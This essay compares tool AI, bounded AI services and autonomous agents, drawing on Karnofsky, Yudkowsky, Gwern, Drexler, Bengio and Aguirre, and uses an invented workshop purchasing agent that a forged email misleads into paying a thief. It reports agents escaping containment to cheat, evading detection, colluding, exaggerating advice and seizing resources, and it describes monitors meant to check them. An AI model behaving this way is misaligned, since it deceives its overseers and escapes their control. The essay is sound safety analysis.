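# Tools, Services and AI Agents That Act Over Time: What Safety Duties Should Follow

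## Three ways of sorting AI systems, and why agents fit them badly

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, with limited human involvement between steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that agents have entered the mainstream, with companies using them to write software and conduct business, and individuals using them for everyday tasks. When an agent goes wrong, it can spend someone's money or send a message that nobody approved. Lawmakers, courts and companies therefore have to decide who must check the agent, when they must check it, and who pays for the damage.

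Which safety duties should apply to an agent depends partly on what sort of thing it is. Writers on AI safety have sorted AI systems by whether the machine or a person carries out the action, and by whether the task has limits. Lawyers sort by whether the customer gets a thing or somebody's work. A pocket calculator is easy to classify in all three ways, but an agent that keeps notes, holds permissions and acts for days is hard to classify because of how engineers build it.

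### How an agent works

A present-day agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. In a single call, the model returns one output and stops, and the user decides what to do with the text, as Yao explains in *Acting with AI* (2026). For example, someone who asks for a draft email gets a draft and decides whether to send it.

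To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in an ordinary program, the harness, which calls the model again and again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. This contains the user's request, general instructions, a list of the tools the model may ask for, and a note on permissions, such as which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user first.
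2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a plain message. Control then passes back to the user.

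A single user request can lead an agent to make hundreds of tool calls. The agent's final message is often the least important result. With Codex, for example, the main output is usually the code the agent writes or changes on the user's machine.

The model itself only produces text. A system can change files and send mail because someone has set up its harness to treat some of that text as commands and has given the harness the access to carry them out. The same model can therefore be used in a system that advises or in one that acts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, identifies an agent's closed loop with its surroundings as its distinctive feature. A single model call has no such loop, and a fixed script does not adapt when its surroundings change.

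The loop has no memory of its own, so Codex sends the whole conversation history with every request. OpenAI's interface has an option that would reduce this resending, but Bolin explains that Codex does not use it, mainly so that each request is complete in itself and OpenAI can serve customers who want none of their data stored. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long. As Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

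So agents write things down. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes files of standing rules that the harness loads in full before the loop starts, and ordinary files that the model sees only if the agent opens them. Such notes and files, along with the agent's permissions and commitments, make up its persistent state, meaning whatever it carries from one session to the next.

An agent's persistent state can be stored separately from the machinery that runs it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which the company runs long tasks for customers on its own platform. The system splits each agent into a log of everything that has happened, a harness, and a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where the agent can run code and edit files. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and picks up at the last entry. The sandbox can be replaced too. The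 agent remains the same agent from one day to the next largely because it keeps its log, notes and access rights, so an inspector who examined only the model would miss much of what determines the agent's next step.

### A month of purchasing

In an invented example of this loop, a joinery workshop with a dozen staff uses a purchasing agent for a month. The agent reads the firm's mail, orders supplies such as screws and glue, pays for any order up to $500, and keeps notes. It drafts larger orders and leaves them for the office manager to approve. The company that makes or hosts the agent is its provider. The workshop is the deployer, since it puts the agent to work, and the office manager is the user, who gives it tasks. In a one-person firm, the deployer and the user would be the same person.

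One morning a supplier emails that glue will cost more from the 15th. The harness puts the email in the prompt. The model outputs a request for the stock list, and the harness fetches the list, which shows two weeks' supply. After a second request, the harness fetches the notes, where an entry from the week before records that this supplier delivered late. The model then outputs a $180 order to a different supplier, and the harness places the order and pays. A new line goes into the notes, and the loop moves on to the next email without any person having seen these steps.

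Anthropic has tried something close to it. In 2025 the company had Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude found drinks that the staff wanted and suppliers who sold them. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Both trials used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would make such mistakes. They are more useful for showing how an agent can lose money through a run of small decisions, many of them made under pressure from customers who have learned what it will agree to.

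### Who acts, where the task ends, and what the customer gets

The distinction between acting and advising owes much to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of a research group concerned with AI risk. Karnofsky separated a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, from an agent, which works out the best action and takes it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. Tool AI, in this sense, computes and reports an answer or plan and leaves it to a person to act.

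*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) focuses more on where the task ends. Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that delivers a set result with limited resources in limited time. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals with no time limit. Drexler's favourite example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text, however much the system knows about the world.

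Whether a system's task has an end is a separate question from whether the system itself acts. Yao gives the example of a system told to book the cheapest flight to a conference, which may compare airlines, enter the payment details and buy the ticket without asking anyone. That system acts, but its task ends once it has bought the ticket. Drexler's scheme can include it, since he counts agents among the products that can provide services. Conversely, a program that monitored a firm's accounts year after year but only made recommendations would be a tool whose task had no end.

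Lawyers start from the transaction and ask whether it supplies goods or a service. Sales law covers goods, which are movable things, and product liability can make the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, often without proof of carelessness. A service is work done for another, and the usual test is negligence, meaning whether the provider took reasonable care. Software has never fit either category well. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) finds traits of both in software and argues that agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous.

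Economics offers a sharper account of the difference. Hill (1977), in *On Goods and Services*, put services in a different logical category from goods, rejecting the common view that a service is a good without a physical form. Badja, Touzi and Alix quote his definition in *Contribution to the definition and modeling of service and service activities*. A service is "a change in the condition of a person, or of a good" that results from the activity of another person or firm, with the prior agreement of whoever receives the service or owns the good. A car repair meets the definition, and so does a haircut, in which the barber hands nothing over. Badja and colleagues add that a service exists only while someone is performing it, so a customer cannot inspect it in advance as they could a chair.

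Official statisticians still take an approach similar to Hill's. The IMF's *Chapter 11 Services Account*, a draft for its manual on international accounts, defines services by how they change the condition of whoever consumes them, and notes that a service usually cannot be owned separately from its production. Software is an exception, because people can own it, use it repeatedly and trade it separately from its production, much as they do goods. The draft nevertheless records a cross-border software sale as a service unless the program comes on a physical medium with a permanent right of use. The same program can therefore change category depending on how it is delivered and licensed, which is tolerable in trade statistics but much less so in a rule about who is responsible for an injury.

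The legal labels rest on a simpler contrast between artefacts and ongoing conduct. An artefact is a finished thing that a supplier can deliver and a buyer can examine, such as a document, a program or a set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ongoing conduct is a series of actions over time, each depending on what came before and on the surroundings.

Drexler and lawyers use the word "service" differently. A night watchman on a permanent contract supplies a service in law, but his work fails Drexler's test because it has no set result and no end date. A translation program sold on a disc passes Drexler's test every time it runs, but its buyer has bought a thing rather than a service. Anthropic calls its platform for long-running agents a "hosted service", which is a fair description in law but close to the opposite of what Drexler meant. The phrase "bounded service"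 distinguishes his sense from the others.

### Four systems

| System | Who carries out the action? | Does the task have limits? | What does the customer get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | A person, who drives | Yes: one journey, one set of routes | Arguable: an app on the phone, with hosted maps behind it |
| Hosted translator | A person, who decides how to use the text | Yes: one text in, one text out | Work, which the provider's machines do afresh each time; the result is an artefact |
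| Downloadable model weights | Nobody, until someone builds a system around them | No task yet | A thing: a file to copy, keep and examine |
| Purchasing agent | The agent up to $500, the office manager above it | For each order, yes; for the month's work, only in part | Ongoing conduct if the provider hosts it; a thing if the workshop runs it itself |

The three distinctions do not divide AI systems neatly into one group that combines advice, bounded tasks and things, and another that combines action, open-ended tasks and conduct. The hosted translator fits the first group in leaving the acting to people and finishing in seconds, but it fits the second in that the customer gets work done and never receives the translator. Model weights can't be placed in either group until they are built into a system, because the same file can end up inside a translator or a purchasing agent and has no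 action or task to classify before then.

The purchasing agent's classification can change even when each question is taken alone. Whether it acts or advises depends on the price. At $480 it buys the timber itself, and at $520 it writes a proposal and waits, so the same software can be both an agent and a tool, in Karnofsky's sense, within one morning.

The agent's task is bounded in some respects and open in others. It lasts one month, and each payment is limited to $500, but nothing limits how many payments the agent makes. The task also has no set result. "Keep the workshop supplied" doesn't describe a point at which the work is finished, so the agent stops only because the month ends. Each order looks like a bounded service when viewed alone, but the agent's notes connect the orders, so what it buys on day 20 can depend on a line it wrote on day 3.

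Whether the customer gets a service or a thing depends on whose computers run the agent. If the provider hosts it, another firm's activity changes the workshop's stock and bank balance with the workshop's prior agreement, which is a service by Hill's definition. How far that agreement extends is debatable, because the workshop agreed to purchasing in general but never to this particular tin of glue. If the workshop downloads the weights and a harness and runs the agent on its own machine, no other firm is acting. The workshop has acquired a thing, and the purchasing is its own conduct. The orders, payments and notes could be identical in both cases.

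Gardhouse and colleagues observe that many existing rules presuppose a static artefact whose effects on the world pass through a human user. This combines two assumptions, that the system does not change and that a person is the one who acts. Both usually held for older software, but for the purchasing agent either can fail without the other.

The disagreement matters when something goes wrong. Suppose that on day 4 a forged email arrives in the glue supplier's name with new bank details. The agent copies them into its notes, and on day 19 it pays a $420 invoice into a thief's account. Someone who cares most about who acts would have required the office manager to approve every payment. Someone who cares about limits would have started each order with blank notes, so the false bank details would not have carried over, though the agent would also have lost its record of which suppliers deliver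 late. A product lawyer would look for a defect in the software as sold. A lawyer who regarded the agent's work as a service would ask what reasonable care required, and of whom, in the fifteen days between the email and the payment.

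## The case for AI that advises and leaves the acting to people

In the joinery workshop, nobody looked at the $420 payment before it reached the thief. One way to prevent such losses is to have the AI work out what to do and a person carry out, or at least approve, every action. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2012. AI has not developed as he expected, but researchers are still working on versions of his idea.

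### One calculation, two endings

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs with two instructions each. Both first calculate, from existing data, which action would maximise some parameter, such as the speed of a journey. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, showing the best action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well, while the agent carries out the best action.

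By this definition a tool can be as intelligent as any agent. Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example, plans routes far better than he could, and a driver who dislikes the result can change the settings and try again. The program gains nothing if the driver follows its directions, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive the driver. He called it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something.

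Writers on AI risk were already discussing an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions. In most of these discussions, as Karnofsky read them, the oracle had its own goals and its makers kept it confined. In another version, its makers had designed its goals so carefully that it wanted to help. Both versions made people's safety depend on controlling the machine's motives or getting them exactly right, whereas Karnofsky's tool had no motives and so did not need to be confined.

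He also thought that tools "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software far more intelligent than people in all areas. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that it kept becoming more capable. He suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any. If so, a programmer could leave out the code that executes them.

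Karnofsky was criticizing the Singularity Institute, which hoped to work out safe goals for a powerful AI before anyone switched one on. He put the chance of disaster from such a launch above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. The makers of a tool could test it by reading its plans for mistakes, and could adjust the program before any plan took effect.

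### What the person has to be able to judge

With tool AI, a person is meant to decide whether to act on the machine's output before it affects the world. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and it comes up with two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who saw both plans would know which to reject, but the choice is easy because each plan fits on one line and the fault in the bad one is obvious.

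The workshop's stolen payment is a harder test. Suppose the office manager has to approve every payment, and on day 19 her screen shows "Glue supplier, $420, due today". She knows the supplier and the amount looks normal, so she approves it and the money goes to the thief. To stop the theft, she would need to see that the bank details changed on day 4 and that the change came by email. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the general point that a summary may omit the drawback people would care about, or present the plan in its most attractive light. Gwern adds that users check less as they come to trust a tool.

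Even users who judge advice carefully may overlook what happens when many people follow it. Gwern points out that when many drivers follow the same navigation app, their combined choices change the traffic and can make an area much worse to drive in, even though each driver chose only their own route.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The Singularity Institute answered within months. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that a program could simply summarise its calculation for the user. If Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Similarly, a planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, but no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Anyone who approves such a plan is taking it on faith, so having the program display the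 plan first does not make it safer.

Designers might respond by requiring plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky thought this brought new dangers, because the program would then have to choose its explanations by predicting how they will affect the reader. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program does nothing but display a few sentences saying that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. By the program's measure this is a success, because the disease has gone and the treatment cost nothing.

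Yudkowsky also argued that a safe planner is hard to build. Google Maps doesn't examine every route, and a general planner couldn't examine every possible action. It would need shortcuts, and the plans it found would depend on them. It would also have to understand what the user wants and predict what each action would do. People building agents face the same problems. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the right design, but he thought the same specialists would be needed to judge that.

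In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a program that would calculate a plan, print it by a fixed method and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would study the output, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry out the plan by other means. After a long run of good plans, they could automate more. Yudkowsky replied that asking for a plan's effects means asking for the effects that matter to the person asking. If a program lacked the information that people value music, its plan might free up computer storage by wiping everyone's music collections, and its account of the effects might leave that out. Karnofsky answered that software developers deal with such problems all the time. He said he could judge Google Maps' advice from the map, even though he couldn't have made sense of the raw calculations behind it.

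Whether Karnofsky or Yudkowsky is right depends on the plan. A driver knows what a bad route looks like, and a mistake wastes a few minutes. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. A timetable for a large school may take days to work out, but anyone can check it for clashes. Human approval gives good protection in cases like these. It gives very little when the fault will show only after someone has acted, as Yudkowsky feared with the cancer protein, unless people can first test the plan somewhere harmless, such as a laboratory.

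### Why people might build agents anyway

Even if tools are safer, people may not choose them. Gwern gives two reasons, one about money and one about intelligence.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it gets faster. If a person's review takes up a share *s* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most 1/*s* times faster. A human who accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system limits it to twice its present speed, and a competitor with no human in the loop doesn't have that limit. Review also takes up a larger share of the time as the machine gets faster. If the workshop's agent takes 60 seconds to prepare an order and the manager takes 60 seconds to approve it, her review is half of the total. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the total falls only to 66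 seconds, and her review is about nine-tenths of it.

Human reviewers can also make the results worse. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", in which each player works with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and this still helped them win. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also argues that customers want results more than advice; for example, people ask for directions because they want to get somewhere.

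Gwern's other argument is that agents will also be better at thinking, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", accurate to one part in a thousand. With examples picked at random, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose its examples, it can repeatedly test the midpoint and discard half the scale, which takes about ten steps. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). Real problems are messier, but the Go-playing program AlphaGo shows a similar effect. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that had never come up in human games.

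A more abstract version of the argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and merely report its answer. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument compares only what tools and agents can achieve, so it doesn't show which is safer.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of the economic argument. Some people had told him that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals either, and that the remedy was security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The economic argument is convincing as a forecast of what an unregulated market will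 do, but weaker as an objection to a rule, especially where speed matters little, as with a timber order, where a minute of the manager's time adds almost nothing to the cost.

The argument about intelligence also applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Many of the choices on Gwern's list are internal to the program, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing or which stored examples to study next. A tool can make all of these choices, because they don't affect the outside world until the program displays something. Collecting new data is a harder case. Karnofsky would let a tool take a small, fixed set of safe actions, such as running a web search, and have it print a request for anything else. People could drop particular reviews once experience showed they weren't needed.

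This is a sensible way to run a project, but a tool gradually becomes an agent as it gains permissions. Some skills also seem to require action to learn. Gwern notes that a record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that could only study the record would have nothing to copy. The program has to try a movement, see what happens and try again. Defenders of tools can move those trials into a laboratory or a simulation, but they can't avoid them.

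### How the 2012 prediction fared

Karnofsky was among the first to lose confidence in the tool approach. Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI as one of the issues in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, seemed to make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also been counting on people being able to see how a program reached its answers, which modern training methods made extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible.

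For a while, events then seemed to favour Karnofsky's original view. ChatGPT and similar chatbots produced text and left people to decide what to do with it. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a LessWrong discussion from April 2023, one contributor credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing these systems, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were rushing to turn text generators into agents. Another observed that chatbots already handled ordinary requests with common sense, whereas earlier writers had expected them to take requests disastrously literally. That counts against Yudkowsky, who had listed understanding the user among the unsolved parts of a planning machine.

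Karnofsky's default picture was wrong as a forecast of what people would build, since by 2026 companies and individuals were using agents for everyday work. His technical claim has held up better, because the model itself still only produces text, and anyone who runs the harness can turn an agent back into a tool by removing its access to email and payments. Developers could have stopped at tools but built agents because agents were worth more.

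Some writers hold that all present AI is a tool. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) argues that a full agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on its own conduct, and that machines currently can't do this. On this view, talk of machine agency distracts from the people who design and control the machines. That is a good reason to hold those people responsible. But whether or not the purchasing agent has intentions, it pays a $480 bill without asking anyone, so the workshop still doesn't get the pause that Karnofsky wanted.

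Karnofsky's belief that a tool would have no motives looks more doubtful now. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. He thinks this behaviour is partly caused by how developers train the underlying models. If he is right, taking away a model's access to email and payments would not be enough, because the model might still slant its advice.

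### Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative is an AI that predicts what will happen without preferring any outcome. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), partly as a research tool for building more intelligent systems safely. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal organisation with $40 million in philanthropic funding, to develop an alternative to the AI that large companies sell.

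*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. It traces the trouble with current models to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. Developers then reward answers that human evaluators like, which encourages a model to influence its readers. A system trained this way can acquire goals that nobody specified, even if it only writes text.

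The core of Scientist AI is a program called the Predictor, which estimates how probable it is that a statement is true. Before training, its makers sort their data into established facts, such as direct measurements, and claims that somebody made. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that places Scientist AI within a wider set of safeguards, gives the example of a company declaring that its product is safe. The training data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor would still have to estimate whether the product is safe. The workshop's agent made the mistake that this sorting is meant to prevent. On day 4 it recorded new bank details for the supplier as fact, when it should have recorded that an email in the supplier's name gave those details.

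The Predictor's makers must also never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. They train it on a fixed set of data and may not choose between two versions by comparing how well each did in use. Results from the outside world can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor can therefore forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training gives it no reason to favour one effect over another. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to sustain a long-running scheme.

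Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor anyway:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To use invented figures, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

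The proof doesn't give actual values for *R* or *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many mutually consistent false reassurances, and few Predictors would produce such a pattern by accident. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful results. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a working system. The result also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, human misuse or hazards that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method for doing it.

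The Predictor can advise people directly, much as Karnofsky intended. LawZero also has in mind a system that would watch, judge and block the models that companies already run, as described in Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the probability of particular harms if the agent went ahead, and the surrounding program would block the action if the added risk exceeded a set limit.

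This is a large change from 2012. A machine can check another machine's actions quickly, which answers much of Gwern's complaint about slow reviewers, but people no longer review each action. Instead, they decide beforehand which harms to count and how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues state that their proof covers only the Predictor and doesn't show that an agent built on it would be safe.

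### Limiting the combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would let AI systems act but would restrict how general and intelligent those systems can be. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* separates autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Aguirre would allow systems that are strong in any two of these but prevent those strong in all three, because they could broadly replace people and would be the hardest to control. He would enforce this with limits on the computing power that developers use, and with much stricter liability for systems that come close to combining all three.

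A self-driving car would pass because it acts alone and drives well but does little else. A brilliant general adviser that never acted unprompted would also pass, but it is the scheme's weak point because a short harness program can give it the missing autonomy. Anyone who obtained the adviser's weights could write one, so a rule that covered only the system as first sold would miss the change. A limit on computing power avoids this by limiting how capable the model itself can be, though it will need frequent revision as engineers learn to get the same ability from less computing.

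The proposals would treat the workshop's $420 payment differently:

| Proposal | Can the system pay by itself? | When do people decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | No. It drafts the payment and explains it. | Before each payment |
| Scientist AI as adviser | No. It estimates the probability that the account really is the supplier's. | Before each payment |
| Scientist AI as a check on an agent | Yes, if the predicted risk is under the limit. | In advance, when they choose the harms and set the limit |
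| Aguirre's restriction | Yes, unless the system is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. | In advance, when they decide which systems to allow |

The workshop could accept any of these rules, since its manager can approve ten payments a day in ten minutes. At the same rate, a company that makes 10,000 payments a day would need about 21 people working full time on approvals, and would have a strong reason to look for a rule that lets the machine pay.

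## The case for AI as a collection of bounded services

A company with 10,000 payments a day could let an AI system make them if each payment were a separate job with a fixed end. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, based his account of advanced AI on jobs of this kind. Under "comprehensive AI services", as he called it, AI could become more capable than people at every task without any single system pursuing long-term plans of its own. He shared the idea with AI safety researchers in a series of documents between 2016 and 2018, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the collected version in 2019.

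### A service that makes other services

At the time, many people who worried about advanced AI imagined a machine that would rewrite its own program, get better at rewriting it, and soon far exceed human intelligence. Drexler agreed that AI might speed up its own development with no obvious limit, but he expected this to happen through ordinary research. If AI gradually becomes able to do every human task, it will also become able to do the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips and comparing training methods. Automating each task speeds up the rest. No machine has to modify itself for this to happen, because the work can be spread across many systems, as today's research is spread across many laboratories.

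Drexler explains general intelligence in a similar way. A generally intelligent person can learn to do new things, and he takes the software equivalent to be the ability to supply a new capability on request, which he counts as one more service. Suppose an engineering firm wants a program that designs footbridges, and none exists. One system would discuss the request with the firm, another would propose how to build the program, and others would train it, look for faults and monitor it in use. None of these systems can do everything, but together they can produce a system for any task, including building better development systems. "Comprehensive" in Drexler's phrase therefore covers the same range of tasks as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

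The products of such a system include agents. A self-driving car is an agent, since nobody approves each turn of the wheel, but it doesn't need the ability to redesign itself. Its maker can collect driving records from the whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. With *N* cars, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/*N* of the time, so a thousand cars gather in a day what would take one car almost three years.

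Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. He imagines an expert who has taken a drug that blocks new long-term memories but who still solves hard problems brilliantly. People would call this expert intelligent. Likewise, a released version of an AI program can be highly competent without changing after its release.

### Why a translator has no use for power

Translation is Drexler's main example of a narrow task that requires wide knowledge. A program can't translate a history of chemistry well without some knowledge of both subjects, or a novel without some understanding of why people behave as they do. Developers therefore have good reason to give translation programs more and more knowledge of the world. Drexler cites a Google system that learned to translate between 12 pairs of languages with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), no more than the version for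 a single pair. The system learned to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, but its task was still limited to translation.

These limits matter because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014, intelligent agents with very different goals can come to seek the same few things: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and control of more resources. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had earlier remarked that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

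Drexler replied that this applies only to goals that reach indefinitely into the future. His services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Suppose a translator has ten seconds to translate a page, and its developers score it in training as follows:

score = quality of the text delivered within ten seconds − cost of the computing used

Now suppose that the translator uses one of those seconds to work out how to copy itself to another computer, so that nobody can switch it off. That leaves less time for the text, so the score falls. The copy might still be running tomorrow, but tomorrow's translations add nothing to today's score, and neither does a larger computer that arrives after the deadline. A more intelligent translator would still gain nothing from such plans. Training favours versions with higher scores, so it should tend to remove this sort of planning.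 Drexler argues that the parts of a well-optimised system would have no spare time to think about world domination.

The argument is sound for the translator, but it depends on what the system could do before the deadline. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked what would happen if a service found that it could seize many more resources to help with its bounded task. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report, answered that it would seize them. The hope was that the service could not take and use very much in the time allowed. Ten seconds may be short enough to prevent this, but a month gives a capable system far more opportunity, even if its goals don't extend past that month.

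Drexler also accepts that something like Bostrom's five goals will appear in the economy as a whole. People keep software that works and delete software that doesn't, and companies compete for better technology and more resources. He compares these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light, because they don't require any one system to have a will. But companies and governments have long-term aims, and could use even a perfectly bounded service to pursue them.

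### What the design is supposed to make safe

Drexler claims four main safety advantages for this way of building AI. The first is that developers can test a stable product before they release it. They can also test its parts separately, such as a car's vision system without putting the car on the road. If the product doesn't change after testing, customers use the version that passed. This is a real advantage over a machine that rewrites itself, but a smaller one for an agent like the one in the joinery workshop, whose model stays fixed while its notes change every day.

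Drexler also separates development from use. A translator doesn't need the tools for building translators, and a better training method has no direct effect on the outside world until someone builds a product with it. He therefore thinks that basic research could run very fast without people taking part in every step. People would set its aims and monitor its results, and they would be much more closely involved with products that act on the world. He doesn't say what the monitors should look for, which is a large gap in a plan that relies on them to catch problems early.

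Another advantage is that independent systems can check one another. One system might propose a bridge design, several others might propose rivals, and a further group might look for faults. Drexler argues that such systems would struggle to cooperate secretly against the people using them, as skeptics feared very intelligent systems would. He says secret cooperation is fragile when there are many participants with different training and information, when most can't observe what the others do, and when a single critic can expose the rest. He also proposes that the systems answer each question without any memory of earlier ones, which leaves them little chance to develop an agreement to cooperate. Much depends on the critics actually being different. If a company uses one model for every role, the critic may miss the same faults as the designer.

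Finally, people would keep control of strategic decisions. Drexler concedes that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading, but strategy leaves people time to think. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although that strategy provides for a very fast response. A machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so its owners need not hand over the choice. The people in charge can approve a general plan and let machines carry it out quickly, which answers part of Gwern's argument about slow human reviewers.

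People can keep control in this way only if the advice is honest. To encourage honesty, Drexler proposes changing how developers score the advice. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 points if the client carried it out, and the client has a 50% chance of accepting it. If developers score the adviser on results, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The adviser could exaggerate the benefits to raise the chance of acceptance to 90% and its expected score to 9. If developers instead score the plan on what would happen if the client accepted it, the score is 10 whatever the chance of acceptance, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

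That removes one reason to manipulate the client, but commercial pressure remains. Drexler himself warns that if companies compete to have the most popular adviser, the winner may be the one that tells people what they like to hear.

### When services are joined together

Drexler didn't claim that his model guarantees safety. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A collection of services that can build anything can also build a dangerous agent, and he thought somebody would probably do so unless others actively prevented it. One of his examples is a system with full internet access, trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause the fall by spreading false news or crashing a power grid.

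He also worried about dangers that nobody intends. Services that are harmless alone might begin to behave like an agent when linked, and he called for more research on the conditions that would prevent this.

The joinery workshop shows how easily services can combine to cause harm. Suppose it replaces its purchasing agent with four bounded services, none of which remembers anything between jobs:

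| Service | What it receives | What it does | When it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | One email | Enters new prices, dates or bank details in the supplier file | When it has updated the file |
| Stock planner | The stock list | Lists what the workshop needs | When the list is complete |
| Buyer | One item on the list, and the supplier file | Places one order of up to $500 | When the supplier confirms |
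| Payer | One invoice, and the supplier file | Makes one payment of up to $500 | When the bank confirms |

On day 4 the forged email arrives, and the mail reader enters the thief's account number in the supplier file. On day 19 the payer receives the $420 invoice, looks up the account and pays the thief. Each service has done its job within its limits. The workshop has removed the agent's memory, but it still needs a supplier file, and that file now carries the false information from one day to the next. Drexler might suggest an independent checker that phones the supplier about any change of bank details. This would stop the theft, but someone has to realise beforehand that this pair of services needs a checker.

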